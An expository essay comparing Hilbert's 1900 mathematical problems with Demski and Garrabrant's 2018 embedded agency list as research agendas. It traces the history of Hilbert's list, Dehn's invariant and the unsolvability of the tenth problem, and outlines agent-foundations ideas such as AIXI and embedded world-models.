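# Hilbert's 1900 problems and the embedded agency problem list compared as research agendas

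## The two lists and the features compared

Hilbert's problems are 23 questions and projects in mathematics that the German mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900. The embedded agency list is a collection of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person or a robot. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published the list in 2018. Both lists have served as research agendas, which state what a field should work on next. Mathematicians still measure progress against Hilbert's problems. The programme of their international congress in July 2026 included lectures on the first and sixth, according to the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert’s 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026). The embedded agency list belongs to a much smaller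 field, the theory of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

### Hilbert's lecture of 1900

Hilbert presented ten problems to the second International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris on 8 August 1900. He was 38 and worked at Göttingen, then the world's leading mathematics department. He published all 23 problems in German that year, and Mary Winston Newson's English translation followed in 1902. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* points out that mathematicians make no distinction between the ten he read and the thirteen he added in print.

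Hilbert deliberately addressed mathematicians of every specialty. His problems cover the foundations of arithmetic, number theory, algebra, geometry, analysis and the axioms of physics, and he closed his talk by rejecting the idea that mathematics must split into branches whose members can't understand one another.

Hilbert's *Mathematical Problems* (1900) opens with an essay on what makes a good problem. For Hilbert, a good problem is clear enough to explain to the first person you meet in the street, and hard enough to entice without being out of reach. He conceded that nobody can reliably judge a problem's value beforehand, since that depends on what science gains from it. He was stricter about solutions, which must proceed in a finite number of steps from a finite number of exactly formulated hypotheses. He also accepted a proof of impossibility as a solution, such as the proof that the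 circle cannot be squared.

His third problem is the neatest example of the approach. One can cut any polygon into finitely many pieces and rearrange them into any other polygon of equal area. The problem is whether the same is true of polyhedra (solids with flat faces) of equal volume. The question arose because Euclid needed an argument about limits to prove that two triangular pyramids with equal bases and equal heights have equal volumes. Today the proof uses integration, as *On Hilbert's third problem* (2016) explains. Carl Friedrich Gauss had complained in letters that a fact about simple solids should depend on such methods. If cutting and rearranging always worked, one could prove it without them.

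Hilbert suspected that two solids of equal volume cannot always be cut into matching pieces. To prove this, he asked for two tetrahedra with equal bases and equal heights that cannot be cut into matching pieces, even after adding matching tetrahedra to both. His student Max Dehn supplied the proof in 1900, before the written version of the lecture appeared, according to the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026).

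Dehn's idea was to attach to each polyhedron P a quantity that cutting and regluing cannot change. In modern notation it is

D(P) = Σ ℓ(e) ⊗ θ(e),

where the sum runs over the edges e, ℓ(e) is the length of an edge, and θ(e) is the angle between the two faces that meet there, with every rational multiple of π treated as zero. The symbol ⊗ stands for a product that respects addition on each side. Cut an edge in two and the lengths add back up; slice along an edge and the angles add back up. A cut also creates new edges, but the angles around each of them total π or 2π, so they contribute nothing. Every angle in a cube is π/2, which makes its D zero. In a regular tetrahedron the angle is about 70.5 degrees, which is not a rational multiple of π, and D is not zero. So no amount of cutting turns a cube into a regular tetrahedron, even when the volumes agree.

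### The survey of 2018

Demski and Garrabrant wrote for a different audience and in a different style, publishing their list as a series of illustrated posts with cartoon robots and hardly any theorems. *Embedded Agents* opened the series on 29 October 2018. The series ran on MIRI's site and on LessWrong, a discussion site where many researchers in the field post their work. The paper version, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), describes the text as an informal survey of obstacles. LessWrong's *Research Agendas* index page includes the opening post.

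The field is alignment theory, the theoretical study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. It exists because systems can fail to do this in ordinary ways. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that scores well on its training objective but acts unsafely in a different setting, perhaps because the inputs have shifted or the reward never described the goal correctly.

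Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that seeks to describe mathematically how agents reason and choose when they are part of their own environment. The name comes from an earlier MIRI agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, and Demski and Garrabrant call their list largely a reworking of that agenda. They liken agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Engineers work backwards from what a system must do, while Demski and Garrabrant work forwards from whatever confuses them. They worry that the current basic concepts of agency stop working once the agent is inside the world, and that developers who build powerful systems with those concepts would be in a bad position. They do not claim that any particular unsolved puzzle will cause a particular accident, and they leave out the long argument over whether AI safety needs these particular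 insights.

"Embedded Agency" uses two robots to explain its problems. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

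Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a precise mathematical model of Alexei. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. It discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those that remain. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer can run AIXI itself, so the agent is more powerful than any world it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic".

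Emmy plays real life, so her environment contains her and she has none of Alexei's advantages. She has no clean channels for input and output, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. An agent like Emmy is called an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these four traits overlap, but the traits inspired the survey's four headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (handing an agent's goals to a more capable successor) and subsystem alignment (keeping an agent's own parts from working against it).

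One entry on the embedded agency list is the question of how an agent can model a world larger than itself. Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of learning from evidence, starts with a set of complete descriptions of how the world might be, each with a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as observations come in. Emmy can't store even one complete description, partly because it would have to include a model of Emmy as big as Emmy herself.

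Approximate descriptions are good enough for some purposes. If a hypothesis starts with probability p, a Bayesian's accumulated prediction error, on the usual logarithmic scale, exceeds that hypothesis's own error by at most log(1/p). For a starting probability of 1 in 1,024, the excess never goes above ten bits. This bound holds even if every hypothesis in the collection is false, but few other guarantees do. When the truth is not in the collection, the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may not match the frequencies of events, its estimate of an average may be arbitrarily bad, and it may get causes wrong. The known results about how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, all assume that the true world is among the hypotheses.

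Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief for an agent inside the world, with foundations about as strong as those Bayesian reasoning provides for an agent outside it. They say explicitly that their complaint about AIXI is not that it is too slow to run. They side with theorists who study unrunnable models to understand something, and they would accept an unrunnable answer here too.

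### Five features

No substantial comparison between a list of alignment problems and Hilbert's list seems to have been published, so the one made here is original analysis. The closest comparison is about moral philosophy. According to *The most important unsolved problems in ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, anyone who worked on one of Hilbert's problems was doing respectable mathematics, and ethics suffers from not having such a list, because graduate students fall back on old coursework or on whatever is fashionable. That claim is about prestige and leaves open how much the wording of the problems contributed to their success. Answering that question requires separating the features a problem list can offer, and five seem worth distinguishing.

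- A definite statement: the entry has one reading, and on that reading a claim is either true or false. Example: 2 raised to the power √2 is not a root of any polynomial with integer coefficients (a case that Hilbert gave in his seventh problem).
- A solution criterion fixed in advance: before anyone has an answer, people agree on what would count as one. Example: the pair of tetrahedra in Hilbert's third problem.
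- Judges whose verdict rival schools accept: people or procedures that can settle the matter even for those who hoped for a different result. Example: the computer verification of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof about the densest packing of spheres, part of Hilbert's eighteenth problem.
- Prestige, either from the standing of whoever posed the problem or from rewards for solving it. Example: the million dollars that the Clay Mathematics Institute attached to each of its seven Millennium Problems in 2000.
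- Separability: someone can work on one entry without settling the others. Example: Dehn finished the third problem while the first was wide open.

Having more of each feature does not necessarily make a list better. Hilbert's problems vary greatly in precision, and the historian Jeremy Gray, in an interview with the Simons Foundation, defends the vague ones as "vague for a purpose" because they leave later mathematicians room to interpret them.

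For Hilbert's third problem, a definite statement is nearly enough to determine what counts as a solution, but for his first problem it is not. The first problem asks for a proof of the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinity lies strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The claim is precisely stated, but Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it, and mathematicians still disagree about whether that settles the problem. Hilbert had allowed for proofs of impossibility but had not said which axioms the proof must start from, and Gödel himself went on looking for better ones.

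Someone also has to apply a criterion, and in mathematics software can now do part of that work. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians with a set of open problems, directs readers to an atlas of machine-checked Lean proofs, maintained by Mario Brčić, that includes verdicts on submitted solutions. Such a check establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted proved. *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, a LessWrong post, tries to reduce each problem to a proposition that is true or false, with AI-written Lean code. A reader objected that a theorem supposedly about debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a judge, came down to trivial inequalities between integers whose variables had debate-related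 names. If the reader is right, Lean checked the proof correctly, but the theorem made no progress on the alignment problem.

A problem list can also have prestige from its proposer's reputation without prize money, or the reverse. Hilbert offered no money, but he had his own reputation and Göttingen's, and his former student Hermann Weyl later called those who solved one of the problems an "honors class". A million-dollar prize requires more careful wording, because the sponsor needs to avoid a dispute over what counts as a solution.

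Entries can be related and still be separable, as long as progress on one can stand while its neighbours remain open. Hilbert called mathematics an "indivisible whole", and his ninth and twelfth problems are closely related. Demski and Garrabrant insist that their four headings are not four separate problems, and they give an example of one leading into another. Under updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. This handles a fairly broad class of puzzles elegantly, provided that the earlier self could foresee every situation. An agent smaller than its world can't foresee them all, so working out how it should choose leads to the problem of how it should model the world.

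## How Hilbert's list gained its standing

Hilbert's list took decades to gain its prestige, and there was little sign of it in Paris. Hilbert was invited to speak there but had trouble choosing a subject, and from December 1899 he consulted two friends, the mathematicians Hermann Minkowski and Adolf Hurwitz. Minkowski urged him to describe the problems that mathematicians should work on in the future. In a letter quoted by the historian Jeremy Gray, he told Hilbert that such a talk might have "people talking about your speech even decades from now".

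Lecturing on unsolved problems was a gamble, since speakers at such meetings usually presented new methods or results, as MacTutor's *Quotes by and about David Hilbert* points out. In *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, the historian Grattan-Guinness (2000) thinks Hilbert conceived his lecture as a reply to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had argued for the importance of applied mathematics at the first congress, in Zurich in 1897.

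### The talk and its first readers

Hilbert put off writing his talk until May or June, too late for the printed programme, so he didn't give a plenary lecture. He spoke on the morning of Wednesday 8 August in the section on bibliography and history, which met jointly with the section on teaching. The mathematician Charlotte Angas Scott (1900), in *The International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris*, reported that about 1,000 mathematicians had said they would come to the congress but hardly more than 250 did. Sectional meetings averaged about 90 people. Hilbert spoke in German, and his listeners had a French translation.

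The ten problems he read included the continuum hypothesis, the consistency of arithmetic, the axioms of physics and the general equation of the seventh degree. He didn't read two problems that are among the list's best-known successes: the third, which Dehn was about to solve, and the tenth, which asks for a procedure to tell whether an equation has whole-number solutions.

Scott wrote that "a rather desultory discussion" followed. Rudolf Mehmke said that graphical methods he had proposed might solve the seventh-degree equation, but Scott saw no adequate grounds for this claim. Giuseppe Peano objected that his Italian colleagues had already produced the system of axioms that Hilbert's second problem called for. According to MacTutor's *1900 ICM*, a translation of the official record, Peano added that a talk by one of these colleagues, Alessandro Padoa, would address the problem.

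Padoa spoke two days later. He gave seven postulates for the integers, with two undefined operations, which can be read as adding 1 and changing the sign. He then went through the proof that the seven are independent (none follows from the others) in such detail that he seems to have run out of time. But in his printed text, Hilbert put consistency ahead of independence. He wanted a proof that the axioms can never lead to a contradiction. One can argue that Padoa's postulates are consistent because the ordinary integers satisfy all seven, but that assumes the integers themselves are free of contradiction. Hilbert had used this kind of argument for geometry, by translating its axioms into statements about numbers, but he wrote that arithmetic needed a direct method. He also wanted the proof to cover the real numbers, not just the integers.

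The first serious objection to the list was about what would count as a solution. Hilbert didn't answer it when he reprinted the text. Padoa returned to the subject in 1903 with an article called "Le problème no. 2 de M. David Hilbert", one of the earliest publications on any of the problems.

Hilbert seems to have attached little importance to the occasion. According to Grattan-Guinness, he wrote to Hurwitz about the congress two weeks later without mentioning his own lecture. A five-page report in the Swiss journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique* gave the lecture five lines. The *American Mathematical Monthly*, however, reported that it was well received. But the same two sections spent a large part of Friday morning debating whether scientists should adopt Esperanto, and nobody seems to have wanted to spend as long on Hilbert's problems.

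Most mathematicians encountered the list in print. The Göttingen Academy published all 23 problems in 1900, probably without refereeing, and Minkowski was already reading the printer's proofs in July. *L'Enseignement Mathématique* printed a summary of the talk. In 1901 a German research journal reprinted the full text with three additions, including a paragraph crediting recent work by Hurwitz that Hilbert had forgotten to cite. The same year a French review published a free translation of the preamble and ten problems. Léonce Laugel translated the full text into French for the congress proceedings, and Newson's English version followed in 1902. The main German reviewing journal listed the problems by title but accidentally omitted three.

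By the time the proceedings appeared, the organisers had changed their minds about Hilbert's lecture and printed it among the plenary addresses because of its importance. This is partly why people still disagree about whether it was a plenary address.

### Where the prestige came from

Some of the list's prestige came from the reputation Hilbert had before he spoke. He had settled the main questions of invariant theory (the study of expressions that stay the same under a change of variables), written a celebrated report on number theory, and published a book on the foundations of geometry in 1899. In September 1900 the German mathematicians' association elected him chairman. In *David Hilbert and His Mathematical Work*, a 1944 obituary, Weyl recalls a mathematician telling Hilbert, "You have forced us all to consider important those problems which you considered important."

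Weyl didn't think the quality of Hilbert's research could explain his influence. Gauss and Riemann had also worked at Göttingen and were at least his equals, yet they made little stir among their contemporaries and founded no school. Hilbert liked company and taught his closest students on long walks in the woods. Göttingen was a small town where professors had high social standing and young researchers had few other duties. Many young Americans came to study under him between 1900 and 1914.

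Dehn was the first of Hilbert's students to raise the list's standing by solving one of its problems. He solved the third problem so early that the 1902 English translation of the lecture announces his proof in a footnote and cites where it appeared. Readers could see that at least one of the problems was within reach of a young mathematician.

In the same obituary, Weyl called those who solved one of the problems the "honors class". The phrase is good evidence of how mathematicians saw the problems by 1944, but weaker evidence of how they saw them in 1910, since Weyl was a devoted former student looking back over more than forty years.

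Periodic reviews of the problems also let readers see what was still open. Ludwig Bieberbach published one in 1930, on the lecture's influence over the previous thirty years. He had solved part of the eighteenth problem, so he had some stake in the list's reputation. A Soviet volume edited by P. S. Alexandrov followed in 1969; Grattan-Guinness calls the study of the problems a Soviet speciality. The American Mathematical Society published two volumes edited by Felix Browder in 1976.

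Paul Cohen's Fields Medal of 1966 connected Hilbert's list to a formal honour. The International Mathematical Union gives the medal to young mathematicians every four years, and Cohen received it for his proofs about the continuum hypothesis and the axiom of choice, another principle of set theory. Only the continuum hypothesis is explicitly one of Hilbert's problems. Georg Cantor had posed it long before Hilbert included it, and such a deep proof might well have won the medal without the list.

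Fashion also raised the list's standing. After the Second World War several groups competed to be seen as Hilbert's heirs, and in Gray's account the pure mathematicians around Bourbaki won. Bourbaki was the collective name under which a mainly French group published. One of them, André Weil, praised Hilbert's list in 1947 and singled out three of its unsolved parts: the fifth problem, the Riemann hypothesis and a question about number fields from the twelfth. Gray thinks the problems gained prestige as Bourbaki did, and that the unsolved ones gained more because they had stayed unsolved for so long.

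### Whether the list directed the century

*The most influential speech ever presented in the history of mathematics* (Ezhil, 2009) calls the effect of Hilbert's list on twentieth-century research extraordinary. The published description of Gray and Rowe's (2000) book on the problems says that mathematicians made their reputations by solving individual ones, "such as Fermat's last theorem".

Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, isn't on the list. Hilbert discusses it in his preamble as an example of a narrow question that led to a broad theory. Ernst Kummer's attempts to prove it produced the "ideal numbers" that became central to number theory. The preamble gives similar treatment to the three-body problem, which concerns the motion of three masses under gravity. Neither has a number, and Grattan-Guinness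 asks whether there are really 25 problems. Fermat's Last Theorem stayed famous anyway, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994, so a great problem evidently didn't need a place on the list. The mistake in the book's description suggests how easily people credit the list with successes on problems outside it.

Grattan-Guinness excuses some of the other gaps. Hilbert set no problems in matrix theory or mathematical statistics, but few people in 1900 thought of these as separate branches of mathematics. The huge German encyclopaedia of mathematics that began to appear in the 1890s had no article explicitly on matrix theory and only a few on topics in statistics. Both subjects grew from the 1920s on.

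He finds the omission of functional analysis more surprising. This field treats functions as points in a space, so that one can ask how close two functions are. Its ideas were already circulating in the 1890s, and Hilbert worked intensively on the closely related theory of integral equations (equations in which the unknown function appears under an integral sign) between 1903 and 1910. Ivar Fredholm, whose discovery Hilbert built on, had spoken about inverting integrals in the mechanics section of the Paris congress on 7 August, the day before Hilbert's lecture. Most of Hilbert's students also worked on something other than the 23 problems, and in the early 1900s many of them were drawn to this new subject.

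A speech that Weyl gave in December 1946 offers a further check. The occasion was a Princeton conference on the problems of mathematics, and he reviewed the outstanding mathematical events of his lifetime. In Weyl, in *Hermann Weyl at the Princeton Bicentennial*, integral equations come first, perhaps above everything else. He then describes

- the uniformisation theorem of Paul Koebe and Poincaré, which belongs to Hilbert's 22nd problem;
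- L. E. J. Brouwer's work on topology in 1911;
- Hilbert's proof of Waring's problem, on writing whole numbers as sums of powers;
- general relativity and quantum mechanics;
- the long dispute over the foundations of mathematics, which bears on the second problem.

Several shorter items, such as Bieberbach's work on crystal patterns, also match Hilbert's list. But integral equations, Brouwer's topology and Waring's problem don't, and the two physical theories fit only under a very loose reading of the sixth problem. Weyl warned that his selection was subjective and favoured Central Europe and the years of his youth. That bias should have helped Hilbert's problems, yet Weyl never mentions the 1900 list in this speech, though he had written of an "honors class" two years earlier.

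### Poincaré's address of 1908

Poincaré tried the same task eight years after Hilbert. Gaston Darboux read Poincaré's address, "The Future of Mathematics", to the congress in Rome on 10 April 1908 because Poincaré was unable to deliver it. Poincaré (1908) wrote in *Poincaré on the future of mathematics* that the right way to foresee the future of mathematics is to study its history and its present condition. He discussed where each branch of the subject might go, but he set no numbered problems and mentioned none of Hilbert's.

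In the address, Poincaré (1908) describes how mathematicians changed what they meant by a solution. For the Greeks, a good solution used only ruler and compass. Later mathematicians accepted formulas with roots, and later still formulas with algebraic or logarithmic functions. As the meaning widened, the insoluble problems became the most interesting. Hilbert had drawn a similar lesson from impossibility proofs. Both men knew that what counts as a solution can change after a problem is posed, as later happened with the continuum hypothesis.

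Mathematicians could also read Poincaré's text in Czech by 1909 (Poincaré, 1909, *Budoucnost mathematiky*) and in English by 1914. Davis and Mumford (2008) returned to it after a century in *Henri's Crystal Ball*, partly for amusement. Nobody had kept track of how its predictions turned out in the meantime. Poincaré was president of the 1900 congress and at least as eminent as Hilbert, so neither rank nor circulation can account for the difference in standing between his text and Hilbert's list.

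The obvious explanation for the list's standing is that it posed specific problems. A mathematician can announce a solution to Hilbert's seventh problem, but a survey gives no such target. Poincaré's career also supports this explanation. A specific question from his 1904 paper, whether every closed three-dimensional space in which all loops shrink to a point is a sphere, still carries his name and became one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Problems. Still, one comparison can't isolate the cause, because the two men's legacies also differed in other ways. Poincaré died in 1912 and left no school like Göttingen's, while Hilbert lived until 1943 and Bourbaki promoted him afterwards.

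### Separate puzzles or one programme

*Hilbert's wide program* (2017) argues against seeing the Paris lecture as a set of puzzles. Otto Blumenthal, Hilbert's first doctoral student, called him "the man of problems" in a 1922 sketch. The phrase captures a common view of Hilbert, in which the lecture was a games-and-puzzles column of supreme quality. *Hilbert's wide program* grants that the assumptions behind this view contain a good deal of truth, but argues that together they play down the philosophical unity of Hilbert's thought and conflict with his unpublished writings.

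The lecture partly supports this. The second problem matters because Hilbert had made the consistency of geometry depend on that of arithmetic, and in the sixth he wanted physical theories to follow the model of his geometry. He also advised mathematicians who were stuck on a problem to look for a more general standpoint from which it is one link in a chain of related problems. But before the last problem he remarked that he had kept the others "as definite and special as possible", because such problems attract people most and often have the most lasting influence. He wanted to use specific problems to draw people into a larger programme.

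The list's influence is hard to measure. If Hilbert's real legacy was a way of doing mathematics from axioms, a count of solved problems will understate it. But he also spread that approach through his book on geometry, his other lectures and his students, so its spread can't all be credited to the 1900 lecture.

### What the list caused and what it recorded

Mathematicians already considered some of the problems on Hilbert's list important. Cantor had posed the continuum hypothesis, and Bernhard Riemann had stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. People would have worked on both without Hilbert, who could at most increase the reward for solving them.

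Blumenthal later judged, however, that rather few of the problems on the list came from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research. The fourteenth, for example, grew out of Hilbert's own proofs about invariants from the early 1890s. Masayoshi Nagata settled it in the negative in 1959, but it might have received far less attention if someone else had posed it. The list's bias toward Hilbert's own interests makes it a poor survey of mathematics in 1900, but it also makes the list's later success better evidence of his influence.

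There is direct evidence that the list influenced a few mathematicians. Sergei Bernstein travelled from Paris to Göttingen in 1904 to present his solution of the nineteenth problem, on whether certain equations always have smooth solutions. According to Gray, Bieberbach, who proved in 1908 that each dimension has only finitely many types of crystal symmetry, wanted the fame that a Hilbert problem could bring. Other solutions came about less directly. Teiji Takagi, who had studied at Göttingen in 1900, published a major generalisation in number theory in 1920. Emil Artin came across it almost by accident in 1923 and used it in work that enabled Helmut Hasse to solve the ninth problem in 1927. Hilbert's teaching, his problem and luck all played a part, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

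The evidence that the list shaped whole fields is much weaker. Gray says that Hilbert's problems surely animated the growth of algebraic number theory, and that much of the theory of partial differential equations goes back to work inspired by the nineteenth problem. He knows the history well and may be right, but number theory was already one of Hilbert's two main specialities, and he had written the report that a generation learned it from. To separate the list's influence from the rest of Hilbert's, one would want to compare how much work went into listed and unlisted problems before and after 1900, which neither Gray nor Grattan-Guinness does. The evidence supports the claim that the list led some mathematicians to choose particular problems and made success more rewarding, but not the claim that it directed the century's mathematics, which the history of integral equations and topology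 counts against.

Grattan-Guinness suspects that the list's glamour "may have distorted priorities somewhat". The fifth problem is the most likely example. It asks how much of the theory of continuous groups of transformations still holds without the assumption that the functions involved are differentiable, meaning that they have a well-defined rate of change. Weil had promoted the problem in 1947, and Jean-Pierre Serre, another member of Bourbaki, badly wanted to solve it as a young man. Andrew Gleason, Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin solved it in 1952. Serre said in 1986 that their solution had almost ended the subject, and that he could think of only one remaining question, which would have no application as far as he could see. Hilbert had also posed a broader version about functional equations in general, which was still far from fully answered in 2000. Grattan-Guinness found that even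 the Soviet and American review volumes hardly distinguished the two versions.

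## The tenth problem and the Riemann hypothesis

The tenth problem was less open to this kind of confusion because Hilbert stated it in a single sentence. He asked for a process that decides, in a finite number of operations, whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients and any number of unknowns has an integer solution. Mathematicians call such equations Diophantine, after Diophantus of Alexandria.

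Some of these equations are easy. For example, x² + y² = 3 has no solution, because the only squares small enough to use are 0 and 1. Others are very hard. Nobody knew of a solution to x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three 17-digit numbers (one of them negative) that satisfy it.

A computer can try whole numbers in order of size, and if the equation has a solution, the search will eventually find it. If there is no solution, the search goes on forever, and no number of failures shows that the next attempt will fail. Hilbert wanted a process that stops in both cases.

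### Defining an algorithm

Finding such a process would not have required a definition of "process", because mathematicians had used algorithms since Euclid and could have recognised a new one by reading it. But proving that no such process exists requires ruling out every possible process, including those nobody has thought of. In 1900 "process" had no mathematical definition, so a negative answer could not even be stated.

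In 1936, three mathematicians proposed definitions of what an algorithm can compute. At Princeton, Alonzo Church proposed that an algorithm can compute exactly the functions definable in his lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of other functions. These turned out to be the same as the "general recursive" functions, which Gödel had defined in 1934 using systems of equations. In Cambridge, Alan Turing considered a person calculating on squared paper and reduced the person's work to that of a machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, following a finite table of rules. In New York, Emil Post independently described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or unmarks them.

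Church's definition looks nothing like Turing's, yet Turing proved in an appendix to his paper that they pick out the same functions. Nobody can prove that a definition of "algorithm" is right, because the everyday idea is informal and a proof needs formal statements. But the agreement is evidence for both definitions, since if Church and Turing had each left something out by accident, they would probably have left out different things. Later attempts to strengthen Turing's machine, for example with extra tapes, made it faster but never allowed it to compute anything new. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions capture the everyday idea.

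Agreement could still come from a shared blind spot, and it didn't convince everyone. Gödel told Church in 1934 that Church's proposal was thoroughly unsatisfactory, and he changed his mind only after reading Turing. Turing had argued from the limits of a human calculator, who can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a few squares at a glance, and have only finitely many states of mind. At the 1946 Princeton conference where Weyl reviewed the mathematics of his lifetime, Gödel said that computability had an absolute definition, one that doesn't depend on the choice of formal system.

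Turing used his definition to find tasks that no algorithm can perform. The best-known example today is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If a program H could always answer correctly, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if p would stop, and stops if p would run forever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is impossible, so H can't exist.

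### From programs to equations

Post wrote in 1944 that the tenth problem "begs for an unsolvability proof", and his former student Martin Davis set out to find one. He planned to show that polynomial equations can describe what programs do. A process that could decide whether any given equation has integer solutions would then also decide the halting problem.

The central idea is that of a Diophantine set. A set S of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) is Diophantine if there is a polynomial P with whole-number coefficients such that

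n is in S exactly when P(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 for some natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ.

The composite numbers are an example. A number n is composite exactly when

n = (x + 2)(y + 2)

for some natural numbers x and y, since both factors are then at least 2. For n = 15 one can take x = 1 and y = 3. For n = 7 nothing works, because 7 is prime. The polynomial P is n − (x + 2)(y + 2).

Conditions can also be combined. Two equations P = 0 and Q = 0 both hold exactly when P² + Q² = 0, and at least one of them holds exactly when PQ = 0. There is no similar way to express "not", so the equation for composite numbers doesn't lead to one for primes.

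Hilbert's equations allow negative solutions, while Diophantine sets use natural numbers, but a process that answered Hilbert's question would also answer the question for natural numbers. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770 that every natural number is a sum of four squares, so one can replace each unknown x by a² + b² + c² + d² and let a, b, c and d be any integers.

A program can list the members of any Diophantine set by trying every combination of values for n and the unknowns and printing n whenever the polynomial equals zero. Around 1950 Davis conjectured the converse, that any set a program can list is Diophantine. This seemed far too strong to some logicians. It implied that some polynomial defines the set of primes. It also implied that all Diophantine problems reduce to problems with a fixed number of unknowns and a fixed degree, which Georg Kreisel called implausible in a review.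 Both consequences turned out to be true, and nine unknowns are enough for the reduction.

Davis came close to his conjecture almost at once. He proved that for every listable set there is a polynomial P such that n is in the set exactly when

there is a y such that, for every k up to y, P(n, k, y, x₁, …, xₘ) = 0 for some x₁, …, xₘ.

The only obstacle is the phrase "for every k up to y". It requires y + 1 equations to have solutions, where y has no fixed limit, but a Diophantine definition permits only one equation.

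Julia Robinson tried to find Diophantine definitions for particular relations such as z = xʸ. She didn't find one for exponentiation, but in 1952 she showed that one would follow from any Diophantine relation between two numbers u and v in which v grows roughly exponentially with u. This means that for every k, some pair in the relation has v > uᵏ, but v never exceeds a bound such as uᵘ.

In 1959 Davis and Hilary Putnam tried allowing unknowns in exponents, as in x² + 7 = 2ʸ. With exponentials, one can pack a long list of solutions into a single huge number, so one equation can replace many. This removed Davis's obstacle, but they had to assume that there are arbitrarily long sequences of equally spaced primes, which Ben Green and Terence Tao didn't prove until 2004. Robinson found a way to avoid the assumption, and in 1961 the three published a proof that every listable set has a definition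 of this exponential kind. To prove the tenth problem unsolvable, they now needed only a single relation of the type Robinson had described.

Yuri Matiyasevich found one in Leningrad in January 1970, when he was 22. He used the Fibonacci numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. They grow exponentially, by a factor that approaches 1.618. A polynomial can easily express that x and y are neighbours in the sequence, because y² − xy − x² is then 1 or −1. But this doesn't give their positions, and Robinson's condition needs a link between a number's size and its position. Matiyasevich got the link from the fact that if the square of the nth Fibonacci number divides the mth, then the nth Fibonacci number divides m itself. He used this to build a system of polynomial equations that has a solution exactly when v is the Fibonacci number in position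 2u.

The negative answer to Hilbert's question then follows quickly. Number all the programs, and let K be the set of all n such that program n stops on input n. A computer can list K by running all the programs side by side, a few more steps at a time, and printing the number of each program that stops. So K is Diophantine, and some fixed polynomial P(n, x₁, …, xₖ) has a zero exactly when program n stops on input n. If Hilbert's process existed, one could use it on this polynomial to decide, for each n, whether program n stops on input n. Turing's argument shows that no algorithm can do that, so there is no such process.

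### A method that cannot exist

Hilbert asked for a method, and Matiyasevich completed the proof that none exists. Mathematicians accepted this as the solution with little argument, although the impossibility proofs about the continuum hypothesis had left them divided. Anyone dissatisfied with those proofs can propose another axiom. To dispute Matiyasevich's result in a similar way, someone would have to produce a procedure that people recognise as an algorithm but that no Turing machine can carry out, which nobody has done since 1936.

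The result rules out a single process for all Diophantine equations, but not separate methods for particular kinds. Equations with one unknown are easy to decide, and in 1972 Carl Ludwig Siegel gave a method for all equations of degree two. Mathematicians also asked Hilbert's question about other number systems. In January 2025 Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman proved that no such process exists for a large family of systems that extend the whole numbers, for example by including √2. Peter Koymans and Carlo Pagano had announced another proof a few weeks earlier.

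The work on the tenth problem is also connected to the eighth, which includes the Riemann hypothesis. In 1976 Davis, Matiyasevich and Robinson explained how to write a Diophantine equation that has no solutions if and only if the hypothesis is true. If the process Hilbert asked for had existed, applying it to this equation would have settled the hypothesis mechanically.

### The Riemann hypothesis and its formal statement

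The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, and the sum converges when the real part of s is greater than 1. Riemann extended the function to every complex number except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

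The zeta function contains information about primes because the sum that defines it equals a product with one factor for each prime. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to x, and the positions of the zeros control its error. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much more than the square root of x. A zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would lead to larger errors, so the primes would be less regular.

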